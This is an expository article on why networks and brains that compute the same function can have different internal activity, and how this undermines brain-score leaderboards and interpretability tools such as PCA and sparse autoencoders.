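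Networks trained on other tasks vary more. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found a wide range of solutions for each task it examined and traced the differences to the networks' initial connections. Some differences appeared only when the researchers tested the networks on conditions beyond their training. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained on the same task with the same loss function also developed several distinct internal structures, although one population of neurons stayed largely independent across training runs.

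Training therefore narrows the range of possible representations but does not reliably reduce it to one. The hard-only networks described earlier had dissimilar RDMs after ordinary training, even though no one had inserted a matrix or added useless units.

### Computing on encrypted data

In all the linear examples, a weighted sum of the hidden activity can recover the network's output, because the network's second layer computes its output this way. Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show that a system can perform a computation even when no such sum recovers the result. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer perform calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it.

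A toy code shows the principle. To encode a whole number m from 0 to 99, raise 2 to the power m, divide by 101 and keep the remainder:

code(m) = 2ᵐ mod 101

A machine can add two whole numbers by multiplying their codes. If the code for n is the remainder when 2ⁿ is divided by 101, the code for 12 is 56 and the code for 30 is 17. The machine multiplies 56 by 17 to get 952, divides by 101 and keeps the remainder, 43, which is the code for 42, the correct sum. It operates only on the codes, never on 12, 30 or 42 themselves. The method works because 2¹² × 2³⁰ = 2⁴², and it gives the right answer for any two whole numbers whose sum is below 100.

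The format looks almost random. The codes for 12, 13 and 14 are 56, 11 and 22, so neighbouring numbers do not have neighbouring codes. A researcher who fitted a straight line to all 100 codes to recover the numbers would explain only about 3% of their variance, even though the codes contain all the information about the numbers and every sum is exact.

The toy is insecure because anyone could list its 100 codes. Practical schemes use far larger numbers, and add randomness so that one number has many possible codes. Fully homomorphic schemes also allow multiplication, so a computer can do any algebraic calculation by combining additions and multiplications. Each step produces an encrypted result that decrypts to the result of the same step in the original calculation.

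Encryption therefore shows that a system can use a feature at every stage without ever holding it in a format that a simple readout can recover. The structure of a computation can also be hidden in this way. A system could combine parts into wholes systematically, as language does with words, even if no simple analysis could find the parts in its activity.

It does not show that brains or trained networks work this way. Cryptographers designed these codes to defeat analysis, and there is no obvious reason why training or evolution would produce codes that do the same. A nervous system also has to produce signals that muscles respond to, just as both features in the MLP described earlier had to be linearly decodable at its last hidden layer. They don't have to be linearly decodable at earlier layers, but each layer's output has to be usable by the next.

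Computing in this form also takes more operations. Even in the toy code, adding two numbers requires a multiplication and a division. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is generally too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that similar computational demands may push brains and networks towards simpler formats. This is a good argument against encrypted brains, but a much weaker one against the other cases in this section. For example, a network with the hidden activity (3c, r) performs exactly as many multiplications as one with (c, r).

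## What this does to comparisons between models and brains

Researchers usually use regression or RSA to rank artificial networks by how closely they resemble the brain. The largest signals dominate the results of both methods, and systems that compute the same function can have quite different activity, so a high rank could have several explanations.

### How a network gets its score

Researchers show the same stimuli to an animal and to the network, then compare the animal's activity with the activity in each of the network's layers. With regression, the score is usually the correlation between predicted and measured responses to held-out stimuli, while with RSA it is the correlation between the two RDMs.

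*Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-Wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity* (Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli, 2026) uses a typical version of the procedure. The recordings came from macaques and covered 102 neurons in V1, 103 in V2 and 211 in V4, a later visual area. Each layer's score was the median correlation over neurons, and each network received the score of its best layer. The regression first compresses a layer's activations into 25 combinations, chosen for their covariance with the neurons' responses. Covariance depends on the size of a signal as well as on how closely it tracks those responses, so a feature that varies little in the network is less likely to be included in the combinations.

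Researchers often report only the score of a model's best layer. *Net2Brain*, a toolbox for these comparisons, offers this as a condensed alternative to plotting every layer. But it gives networks with more layers more chances at a high score. If the researcher picks the layer using the same data as the final score, the highest of 30 noisy layer scores will tend to exceed its true value by more than the highest of 10 would.

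The public platform Brain-Score combines many such comparisons. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* describes it as a composite of behavioural and neural benchmarks, with separate scores for V1, V2, V4 and IT cortex. Researchers tend to treat the top-scoring network as the best available model of the brain, and some also draw conclusions about the brain's wiring. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) mention two cases in *System Identification of Neural Systems*. Kar and colleagues argued that the visual pathway uses recurrent connections, partly because recurrent networks predicted its neurons better. Nonaka and colleagues found that purely feedforward networks scored higher than networks with branching or skip connections, and took this as a sign that feedforward connections matter in the brain.

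### Estimating the best possible score

To allow for noisy recordings, researchers usually divide a network's score by the noise ceiling. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give the ceiling for responses averaged over n identical presentations as

ceiling = √[ S / (S + N/n) ]

where S is the variance of the reproducible response and N is the variance of the noise in one presentation. If S is 1 and N is 4, the ceiling is 0.45 for a single presentation and 0.71 for the average of four.

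Researchers can't observe S directly, so they estimate the ceiling from how well repeated recordings agree. If the same person saw each picture several times, researchers can compare the recordings from one half of the presentations with those from the other half. But in many experiments each person watches a film or hears a story only once, so researchers have to compare recordings from different people instead.

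One common way to estimate the noise ceiling is to correlate each person's response with the average of everyone else's. This estimate is too low even if all the brains are identical, because the average still contains noise. With five people, a signal variance of S = 1 and a noise variance of N = 4, the average of the other four has a noise variance of 1, so the expected correlation is 1/√(5 × 2) = 0.32. A perfect model of the reproducible response would reach 1/√5 = 0.45, or 141% of the estimated ceiling.

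Differences between people's brains lower the estimate further. Maier and colleagues treat each person's response as a mixture of signals that everyone shares, with weights that differ between people. In the apple example, suppose a voxel in one person responds with c + r and the matching voxel in another person with c − r. Even without noise, the two responses are uncorrelated, so a ceiling based on their correlation would be zero. But a model containing colour and ripeness would predict both voxels perfectly if its weights were fitted to each person separately. Maier and colleagues conclude that existing methods underestimate the true ceiling in different settings.

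Schrimpf and colleagues use a method that deals with this better. It fits a linear regression to predict one person's recordings from those of a group of others, then extrapolates to an infinitely large group. If the others' recordings include enough voxels, the regression can undo the mixing.

The comparison may still fail if people compute the same feature in incompatible ways, a problem Lampinen and colleagues raise. Two ways of computing XOR illustrate this. Suppose an apple may have a mark on its left side, its right side, both or neither, and a monkey eats only apples with exactly one mark. Monkey A computes this with one unit for "left or right" and another for "not both". Monkey B uses one unit for "left, not right" and another for "right, not left". In each monkey, a colour signal accounts for 60% of the variance in activity, and the two mark units account for the other 40%. All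 combinations of colour and marks are equally common, and there is no noise.

A researcher now predicts monkey A's activity, first from monkey B and then from a network that represents colour and copies the two marks without comparing them:

| Predictor | Explained through colour | Explained through marks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey B | 60% | 13% | 73% |
| Copying network | 60% | 27% | 87% |

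The copying network scores well above the supposed ceiling, although a linear readout of it could not separate the apples to eat from the rest. A more flexible mapping from monkey B would not raise the 73%, because monkey B's units respond identically to apples with two marks and apples with none. A larger group would help only if another monkey in it used monkey A's method. Similarly, Lampinen and colleagues' networks trained on hard tasks resembled those trained on easy tasks more than they resembled each other.

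"Noise" is therefore a misleading name for everything that one person's brain activity fails to predict in another's. A model can match this noise ceiling and still miss part of how each brain solves the task. Lampinen and colleagues also warn of the opposite mistake, which is to judge two people's brains closely aligned because they share a few large signals, when their other computations differ.

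In *A two-dimensional space of linguistic representations shared across individuals* (2025), Tuckute and colleagues scanned eight people with high-field fMRI while they listened to 200 varied sentences. They looked for components of the responses that generalised from some participants to others, and found two, which together accounted for about 32% of the explainable variance. A model could therefore capture both shared components and still leave about two thirds of the explainable variance unexplained.

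It is unclear what that remainder contains. Some of it may be computation that people represent differently, and some may be reproducible activity unrelated to understanding the sentences. With eight people and 200 sentences, the analysis may also have missed weaker shared components. But a ceiling estimated from repeated presentations to the same person would include the remainder, so it is the better choice when such data exist.

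### Very different networks score alike

Han and colleagues compared 15 networks on Brain-Score. Eleven were convolutional, and four were vision transformers, which use attention to combine information from distant parts of an image. Their scores varied little, with standard deviations of 0.021 in V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in IT. Lampinen and colleagues cite a much larger comparison, a preprint by Conwell and colleagues whose title refers to 1.8 billion regressions, for the same conclusion that architecture makes surprisingly little difference.

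V1 was the exception, where three VOneNets clearly outperformed all the other networks. The first stage of a VOneNet imitates known properties of V1 neurons.

RSA has produced similar results. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, used it to compare 14 convolutional networks with human fMRI responses. The networks fully captured lower-level representations of real-world objects but not higher-level ones, and they fully captured neither level for artificial objects. The findings were similar across architectures and types of training, with or without recurrent processing.

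A model may not even need to be a network built for vision to match visual responses in the brain well. Net2Brain's developers note that large language models have unexpectedly turned out to be strong models of activity in high-level visual cortex. When Chang and colleagues compared many models of IT responses to faces, a graphics-style model that represents a face as deviations from an average one performed best. Han and colleagues point out that there is no apparent way for neurons to implement some of this model's operations.

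Scores this close have at least three possible explanations. The networks may share simple features that dominate the score, training may lead networks and brains to the same representations, or the regression may be flexible enough to make almost any reasonable network fit.

### A few shared dimensions

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from vision networks with different architectures, tasks and training data, and measured how universal each dimension was, meaning how much it was shared across networks. The universal dimensions best matched human fMRI responses. Reducing a network to fewer than 10 of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its representational similarity to the brain.

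So the networks score alike largely because the same small part of each network produces the score. But this doesn't show that a brain has only ten interesting dimensions, because RSA gives so little weight to the rest. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner, whom Lampinen and colleagues cite, found thousands of components in human visual cortex, within and across individuals, with variances that follow a power law.

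A calculation shows how easily a similarity score could miss most of these. Suppose a brain region has 1,000 components and the variance of component k is proportional to 1/k. The ten largest carry 39% of the variance. CKA weights components by the square of their variance, and by that measure the ten largest carry 94%. If a researcher kept those ten and deleted the other 990, the CKA score between the reduced region and the original would be

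√(1.550 / 1.644) = 0.97

The calculation doesn't reproduce Chen and Bonner's result, because they selected dimensions for universality rather than size. But it does mean that a change can have "little impact on similarity" and still remove most of what a region encodes.

Regression is less lopsided, but the same effect appears when it includes a ridge penalty. If the brain data contain no noise, the share of variance that a network explains is

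R² = Σₖ bₖ [1 − (α / (λₖ + α))²]

where λₖ is the variance of the network's component k, α is the penalty and bₖ is the share of the brain's variance that this component would explain without a penalty. Take the monkey whose neurons respond with 3c and r, so that b is 0.9 for colour and 0.1 for ripeness, and set α to 3. A network that represents only colour, with a variance of 9, explains 84.4% of the monkey's activity. A network that represents colour with a variance of 5 and ripeness with a variance of 3 explains 84.8%.

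If the monkey uses ripeness to decide what to eat, only the second network has the feature that matters, yet the two would rank next to each other on a leaderboard. The first network makes up for the missing feature because its colour signal is strong, and the penalty shrinks a strong colour signal less than a weak one. Two networks can therefore get almost equal scores for unrelated reasons, and those reasons can't be identified from the scores alone.

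Chen and Bonner measured how widely networks share a dimension, not how hard it is to compute, so their results don't show that the universal dimensions are the *easy* features of the controlled experiments. Easy features are plausible candidates because networks tend to learn them early whatever the task, but a hard feature could also be universal if every vision task requires it.

### What an untrained network can predict

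If high scores come largely from the regression, a network with random weights should also score well. Yerxa and colleagues tested this while studying a new training method, in which each stage of a network learns from its own objective and receives no error signals from later stages. They compared their network with others based on the same architecture, AlexNet, including one with random weights.

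In V1, ordinary training to recognise objects gave only a modest advantage over random weights. The full regression could draw on thousands of units, so the researchers repeated the comparison with far fewer. For each neuron, they used lasso to select 5 to 1,000 of the network's units, then refitted the prediction with a ridge penalty.

When the regression could use only a few units, the trained networks generally outperformed the random one by a wider margin. In V1, the random network came closer to the object-recognition network only when the regression could use hundreds of units for each neuron. An untrained network contains many random filters, and a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate many responses. Individual units in the trained network seem to resemble V1 neurons more closely, but the full regression partly obscures this advantage.

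In V2, by contrast, trained and untrained networks differed mainly in how much their few most predictive units contributed to the prediction, and all of them gained about equally from additional units. The ranking of the networks depended less on how many units the regression could use.

Restricting the number of units is a useful test of how much the mapping contributes, but it favours a network that holds a feature in one unit over one that spreads it across a hundred. This helps a researcher who cares about single-neuron tuning, but it is a drawback for one who wants to know which features the network has.

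Yerxa and colleagues also broke the scores down by type of image. In V2, the networks predicted responses to natural-looking textures better than responses to noise with the same spectrum. In V4, prediction fell sharply when the researchers scrambled the images' structure over regions wider than 1.6 degrees of the visual field. The networks generally shared these strengths and weaknesses, so there was little sign that equal overall scores concealed networks that succeed on different images.

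The choice of mapping can matter as much as the choice of network. Adeli, Minni and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses*, replaced the usual linear mapping with one that uses attention to select, for each picture, which locations feed into each brain area. With features from several networks, this mapping predicted responses to natural scenes significantly better than alternative mappings. Some of the prediction error previously attributed to the networks was therefore due to the mapping.

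### Comparisons with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct model of a monkey's visual system, so a leaderboard can't show whether its top entry is right. Han and colleagues used an artificial network whose design they knew in place of the monkey, then tested whether they could identify that design from a set of candidates using standard scores.

The six models were three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), the recurrent network CORnet-S, a vision transformer, and an MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. Each model in turn was the target, standing in for the brain. The matching candidate had the same architecture as the target but had started training from different random weights, except for the MLP-Mixer, where the candidate had identical weights. The researchers used 3,200 images of synthetic objects and sampled 3,000 units from each target layer,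 without adding noise.

For most layers, the correct architecture had the highest median regression score. But for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a different architecture scored highest. When ResNet18 was the target, CORnet-S sometimes scored highest, so a researcher would have wrongly concluded that the "brain" had recurrent connections. Kar and colleagues drew this kind of inference partly from real neurons.

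CKA did better, always ranking the correct candidate first. Other candidates sometimes scored nearly as high, even when the correct one was an MLP-Mixer with weights identical to the target's. When the researchers used every unit in the target layer instead of a sample, the correct candidate scored highest by a clear margin.

Real experiments sample a much smaller fraction of the system. Han and colleagues estimate that single-neuron datasets typically include about 400 neurons across four visual areas, while V1 alone has around 35 million. By their rough calculation, sampling an artificial layer as sparsely would leave between 1 and 200 units, compared with the 3,000 they used.

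The results also depended on the test images. Images of texture and noise, which Brain-Score used for V1 and V2, were the worst at distinguishing the candidates, even in early layers. Photographs from ImageNet or the web did better, as did the synthetic objects. The texture set had only 135 images and the others had at least 3,000, so the number of images may explain some of the difference.

A researcher rarely expects to have the exact architecture in the line-up and may only want to know whether the brain works more like a convolutional network or a transformer. Han and colleagues tried this with 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers as candidates, leaving out the target's own architecture. The counts below are the target layers for which the two families' scores did not differ significantly:

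| Target | CKA | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| VGG13 (convolutional) | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet34 (convolutional) | 7 | 6 |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 7 | 1 |

Even where the averages differed, individual scores overlapped in almost all layers, so a researcher with only a few candidates from each family could easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

AlexNet's regression scores were about as high against real neurons as against another AlexNet, or slightly higher. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that prediction scores may have little more to contribute to identifying a system. The comparison is only suggestive, because biological neurons and artificial units differ in much besides their architecture.

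These tests concern whether brain scores can distinguish architectures, but one could fairly defend the scores as a measure of shared features. If a convolutional network and a transformer learn to represent the same features, a score that can't separate them reflects a real similarity. The experiments still undermine claims about recurrence, attention or convolution that rest on small differences in score. They don't show whether networks with equal scores share all their features or only the large ones.

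### Slow signals in language experiments

Comparisons between language models and brains usually use continuous stories as stimuli, which creates an additional problem. The fMRI signal changes slowly, so each scan resembles the one before it. If researchers assign scans to training and test sets at random, most test scans will have a close neighbour in the training set.

When training and test scans are close in time, a regression can predict responses well without any information about language. Suppose a voxel's responses in neighbouring scans have a correlation of 0.8, which shrinks by the same factor with each further scan. Guessing that each scan equals the previous one then gives a correlation of 0.8 with the true response. If the nearest training scan is 20 scans away, guessing that the response is the same as in that scan gives a correlation of 0.8²⁰, or about 0.01. A regression can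 make such guesses using any features that change slowly enough to show which scans are close in time. A language model's activations may do this simply because each one depends on the preceding words.

Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025), who built a software library for such comparisons, report in *LITcoder* that Hadidi and colleagues demonstrated this kind of spurious performance. Binhuraib and colleagues checked the effect in two datasets, one with 18 people who heard a 56-minute story and one with 49 people who heard *The Little Prince* in English. Randomly assigning scans to training and test sets produced substantially higher scores than dividing the recording into continuous blocks. Removing the scans at the edges of each block reduced the leakage further. They also included artificial features that contain no language and only change gradually over time, which measure how much a regression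 can gain from timing alone.

A second simple confound is word rate, the number of words spoken during each scan. Faster speech may produce stronger brain responses. A language model produces one set of activations for each word or part of a word, which researchers have to combine into one set per scan. Summing them makes the features depend on word rate too. Averaging removes most of this dependence, and in Binhuraib and colleagues' tests averaged activations predicted brain responses about as well as summed ones, so word rate is unlikely to be the main source of the scores.

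In all three datasets that Binhuraib and colleagues analysed, the small language models GPT-2 and Pythia also predicted the brain's language areas better than word rate, models of isolated word meanings or speech-recognition models. One of the datasets used a separate story for testing, which rules out leakage between neighbouring scans. On that dataset, larger versions of Pythia did even better. So the confounds inflate the language models' scores but don't fully explain them.

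The reason for the surviving advantage is less clear. GPT-2 differs from a model of isolated word meanings in many ways, including in how it represents grammar, topic and earlier sentences. Only about a third of the explainable variance in Tuckute and colleagues' sentence data is shared across people, so a model could lead the rankings by capturing a few broad properties of sentences well.

### The case for real convergence

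It is surprising that networks and brains resemble each other at all if their representations can differ as much as the mathematics allows. Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations. The pessimistic one is that all these systems share the easiest features, which dominate the comparison whether or not they matter most. The optimistic one is that learning systems are limited to certain solutions, because only some are efficient to compute, meet the demands of behaviour or can be learned. Robustness to noise in the connections, discussed earlier, would be one such constraint.

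Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Convergent transformations of visual representation in brains and models*, note that natural stimuli evoke similar activity patterns in different people, and take this to suggest a convergent principle. But human brains share much of their anatomy with each other and not with networks, so agreement between people is weaker evidence for convergence through learning than agreement between a brain and a transformer.

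Other evidence suggests that scores track something specific about how a network represents objects. *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* examines whether a system represents an object's identity separately from its pose, background and lighting, so that a change in one does not disturb the readout of another. In monkeys, identity was more separate from pose and background in higher visual regions, and this separation made identity easier to decode. Across 12 datasets, the networks that best matched the biological data also tended to separate such properties most. There would be no particular reason to expect this relationship if shared trivial features fully explained the scores.

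Researchers can also use brain comparisons to reject models, sometimes including ones they would have preferred. In the V1 data that Yerxa and colleagues used, filters designed by hand to respond to particular orientations and spatial frequencies substantially outperformed every trained network. Networks trained to withstand tiny adversarial changes to their images did better than ordinary ones in V1 and V2. The new layer-by-layer network did about as well as these adversarially trained networks, and better than the ordinary network in all three areas. A classifier trained on its V2-like stage also made choices and errors closer to people's than the other AlexNet-based networks did, but it was substantially less accurate on standard images than the ordinary network. Using artificial objects, Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam found a failure in every network they tested.

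The scores can distinguish a good model of V1 from a poor one, and a language model from a word counter. They are much less reliable for distinguishing one well-trained network from another, which is mostly what leaderboards are used for. Han and colleagues recommend more natural test images, larger recordings, and stimuli designed so that rival models make different predictions. For example, some architectures can combine distant parts of an image early on and others cannot, so a researcher could test whether changing one part of a picture alters a neuron's response to another.

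Chen and Bonner favour convergence as the explanation for their universal dimensions. The fact that these dimensions recur in networks trained on different tasks supports this explanation, but shared easy features would recur in the same way. To separate the two accounts, researchers could remove the universal dimensions from the networks and the brain data, then test whether the rest still matches beyond chance. If real constraints shape the whole representation, some agreement should remain in the smaller signals. If the match disappears, the systems may still compute the same things in incompatible forms, as the two monkeys do, and comparing their activity alone could not establish whether they do.

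## What interpretability tools for artificial networks leave out

Interpretability researchers try to work out how an artificial network computes its outputs. They can record every unit without noise, on as many inputs as they like, so if their tools miss features that the network uses, a lack of data can't be the reason. But a network has far too much activity to inspect directly, so most of the tools simplify it first, often by keeping whatever accounts for the most variance.

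### Keeping the top components

Lampinen and colleagues took the MLP that outputs one easy and one hard feature and kept only the largest few principal components of its last hidden layer. With two components, the network still output the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. When they dropped the largest components instead, accuracy on the easy feature fell first.

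Researchers often plot the first two principal components to see how a network organises its inputs. Here the plot would show two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. In networks trained on the hard feature and between one and four easy ones, each extra easy feature moved the hard one to a later component. The hard feature separated the inputs along the third component when there was one easy feature and along the sixth when there were four.

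t-SNE, a nonlinear method for drawing high-dimensional data on a page, tries to keep each point near its closest neighbours and cares less about large distances. It therefore favours large signals less than PCA does. With one easy feature, the hard feature showed up clearly in the t-SNE plots. Four easy features and a hard one can produce 32 clusters, however, and the researchers judged that most of the splits due to the hard feature would be difficult to recognise without labels. They expect hard features to be even more obscure in realistic networks, which may use hundreds of features, but this extrapolates from networks with at most five.

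### Simplified models that fail on harder tests

One safeguard is to check that the simplified network still behaves like the original. This check would reveal the loss in the MLP, because the hard feature has its own output. But Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that a simplified network can pass the check on familiar inputs and still lack something the original needs on other inputs.

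In one study, researchers trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, the transformer has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket, which it does through attention. It computes two lists of numbers for each position in the string, a query and a key, and each position draws most of its information from the positions whose keys have the largest dot products with its query. The first of the transformer's two layers appears to compute each position's nesting depth, and the second uses the depth to find the matching bracket.

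Projecting the second layer's keys and queries onto their four largest components produced a simplified transformer that made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost always correct, but the simplified version's predictions differed from it considerably. The simplified keys and queries seemed to preserve coarse properties, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and to lose finer distinctions needed only for the harder strings.

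A different simplification led to the opposite error. The researchers made each position attend only to the highest-scoring position, instead of reducing the keys and queries. This version matched the original except on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where it was slightly more accurate. Someone who studied it in place of the original would have overestimated how accurate the original is on deeply nested strings.

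The researchers then trained larger transformers to predict the next character in Java functions. Simplifying one attention head at a time changed the predictions more often in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. The gap was widest for predictions that require a precise rule, such as closing a bracket or repeating a name from earlier in the function. One head seemed to find earlier occurrences of the current text and copy what came next. When that head was simplified, predictions for repeated words matched the original model's 75% of the time in Java, and as little as 61% of the time in a language the model wasn't trained on. There was no clear gap for more deeply nested Java, perhaps because the surrounding code often indicates which bracket comes next.

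Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations. The components came from training examples, so they could not reflect variation that appears only in unfamiliar inputs. Alternatively, the features that matter for harder inputs may account for little variance even when the examples include them, as the hard feature does in the MLP. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, and they cover only small models with one part simplified at a time. Either explanation is a problem for researchers who hope to use a simplified model to predict a network's behavior in unfamiliar situations.

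### How a sparse autoencoder works

Much interpretability research now uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are meant to find features without a researcher naming them first. SAEs are based on the idea that a network can represent more features than it has units if each feature is a direction in the network's activity and only a few features are active at a time. An SAE is designed to recover these directions.

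First, an encoder turns the activity x into a much longer list of numbers, called latents:

z = g(Ex + b)

Here E is a table of weights, b is a list of constants, and g is a simple nonlinear function that sets many of the latents to zero. Second, a decoder rebuilds the activity as a weighted sum of directions, one for each latent:

x̂ = Dz + b′

Third, training adjusts the weights and constants to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over inputs:

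‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second penalises using many or large latents. Researchers then look at which inputs activate each latent and try to work out what it stands for.

The loss shows why an SAE may omit a small signal. Suppose a feature is present in a share p of the inputs and, when present, adds a pattern of length a to the activity, at right angles to everything else. Ignore the constants, and fix the length of each decoder direction at 1 so that the SAE can't evade the penalty by shrinking its latents and stretching its directions. Without a latent for the feature, the average loss increases by pa². With a latent that takes the value z whenever the feature is present, it increases by

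p[(a − z)² + λz]

This is lowest when z = a − λ/2, or when z = 0 if a is smaller than λ/2. Having the latent therefore reduces the average loss by

p(a − λ/2)²

if a is greater than λ/2, and by nothing otherwise.

Suppose two features with amplitudes 3 and 1 each appear in a tenth of the inputs, and the sparsity weight λ is 1. A latent for the stronger feature reduces the average loss by 0.625, and one for the weaker feature reduces it by 0.025. The first reduction is 25 times as large, although the stronger feature's variance is only nine times as large. If λ is 2, a latent for the weaker feature doesn't reduce the loss at all, so the SAE leaves that feature out no matter how many latents are available. A latent for a feature that appears in one input in 1,000 also reduces the loss only a hundredth as much as a latent for an equally strong feature that appears in one in ten.

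A popular alternative, the TopK SAE, drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each input. When more than k features are present, leaving out the weakest adds the least to the reconstruction error. The loss doesn't depend on the network's output in either version, so a feature that determines every answer counts no more than an equally large one that has no effect on the output.

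Lampinen and colleagues made the same point about the squared loss but did not train SAEs to test it. In their MLP, an SAE could explain about 95% of the variance without a latent for the hard feature.

### Tests with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of what SAEs lose. They generated artificial activity in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known feature directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and sparsity. The features had similar amplitudes, but their frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000.

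All four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Missing the others had little effect on the variance explained, because with frequencies spread this widely, the rarer half of the features accounts for less than 1% of the variance.

When every feature was equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the uneven frequencies do seem to explain its losses. They don't fully explain the losses of the other three types, which recovered almost nothing even with equal frequencies but still explained about 67% of the variance. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports 200 fits to another artificial dataset, in which some features tend to occur together. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no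 fit recovered all the true features. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activity well by using the wrong directions, or by leaving out directions that carry little variance.

Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones on activity from real language models. The partly random SAEs scored about as well. They got 0.87 for how easily their latents could be interpreted, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, against 0.72. But one of the partly random versions could still learn a good deal. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, and a direction at that limit can have a learned part 0.6 times its full length. The comparison therefore gives more reason to doubt the scores than to conclude that SAEs learn nothing.

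These tests don't vary how hard a feature is to compute, because the artificial features are directions the researchers chose. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) tested a different kind of complexity, the shape a feature's activity patterns form. In two common types of SAE, each latent becomes active when a weighted sum of the activity passes a threshold. Suppose two features lie along the same direction, one at size 2 and the other at size 5. A latent with a threshold low enough to detect the first will also respond to the second.

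TopK SAEs can separate some of these cases because their latents compete, but they use the same number of latents for every input, so they are poorly suited to data in which some features take up one dimension and others several. In experiments ranging from toy data to activity from real models, each type of SAE missed features that violated its assumptions, and a new design that allowed for both complications recovered features the others missed.

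*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that when a concept forms a curved surface in the activity, SAEs tend to cover it with many local, partly redundant latents. The latents still carry the information, but a researcher who examined them one at a time could miss the concept they form together.

No experiment seems to have varied a feature's difficulty while holding its role fixed, then trained an SAE on the resulting network's activations. The MLP with one easy and one hard feature would be a good place to start.

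### What SAEs fail to reconstruct in language models

In real language models, a high reconstruction score can come mostly from a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models that have a few extremely large values in their activity, often at the start of a text. In the middle layers, the first principal component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. If w is that component's share, then

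total error = w × (error in the first component) + (1 − w) × (error in the rest)

where each error is the share of the variance that the SAE leaves unexplained. The SAEs reconstructed the first component almost perfectly, so the error in the rest was close to the total error divided by 1 − w. In GPT-2, w is 0.97 and the total error is 0.4%, which makes the error in the rest about 13%. The extreme case was Qwen-2.5-7B, where the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

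The first component comes from values that help control the model's attention, and earlier work cited by Delisle and Tan found that removing the weights behind those values can severely damage a model. But reconstructing this component is almost no evidence that the SAE has captured the rest. The problem is milder in some published SAEs, such as the Gemma Scope 2 collection, where the error outside the first component was only about 2.1 times the reported error.

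Delisle and Tan propose training the SAE on activity with the first component removed, then adding that component back. This reduced the error in the remaining components by 34% for Qwen, but still left more than a fifth of their variance unexplained. In the other models they tested, the error fell by less than 5%. Removing only the first component also does not help a weak feature compete with the second or the tenth.

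Larger SAEs remove only part of the error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error in three language models. Linear regression on the original activity predicted about half of it, as one would expect if the SAEs were missing whole linear features, because a missing feature appears in both the activity and the error. The rest stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the SAEs gained latents at the same sparsity. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same pieces of text as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work by Templeton and colleagues in which SAEs learned particular cities, foods and chemical elements in an order that followed how often each one occurred, much as in the artificial data.

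Researchers can test whether the error matters by replacing a network's activity with the SAE's reconstruction and running the rest of the network. In tests by Engels and colleagues, both parts of the error worsened the model's next-word predictions in proportion to their size, so the model was using some of what the SAEs failed to capture.

The loss in performance can also depend heavily on the test. *Line of Sight* (2025) describes SAEs trained on a model that answers questions about pictures. Replacing the model's activity with the SAEs' reconstruction at only the image positions reduced accuracy slightly. Replacing it at every position, including the text, reduced accuracy to near chance, and the model no longer gave coherent answers. The paper suggests that this happened because the SAEs had learned mostly from image captions, while the test used more complicated multiple-choice questions.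 If so, the SAEs failed on unfamiliar material, as the simplified transformers did.

It may be better to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to preserve the network's output. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compares SAEs trained this way with ordinary ones, which are trained to reconstruct the network's activity. When both impaired the network's predictions about equally little, the SAEs trained to preserve output used fewer latents per input and reconstructed the activity considerably less accurately. Much of what an ordinary SAE is trained to reconstruct is therefore unnecessary for those predictions. But a feature that affects the output only on rare inputs would still have little influence on this kind of training.

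### What a failed probe shows

A linear probe, like the decoders described earlier, can recover a feature that carries little variance, so it would find the MLP's hard feature if a researcher thought to test for it. But a successful probe may reveal little about what the network has learned, since the easy feature was linearly decodable before training. Probing an untrained copy of the network would show whether a feature was already decodable.

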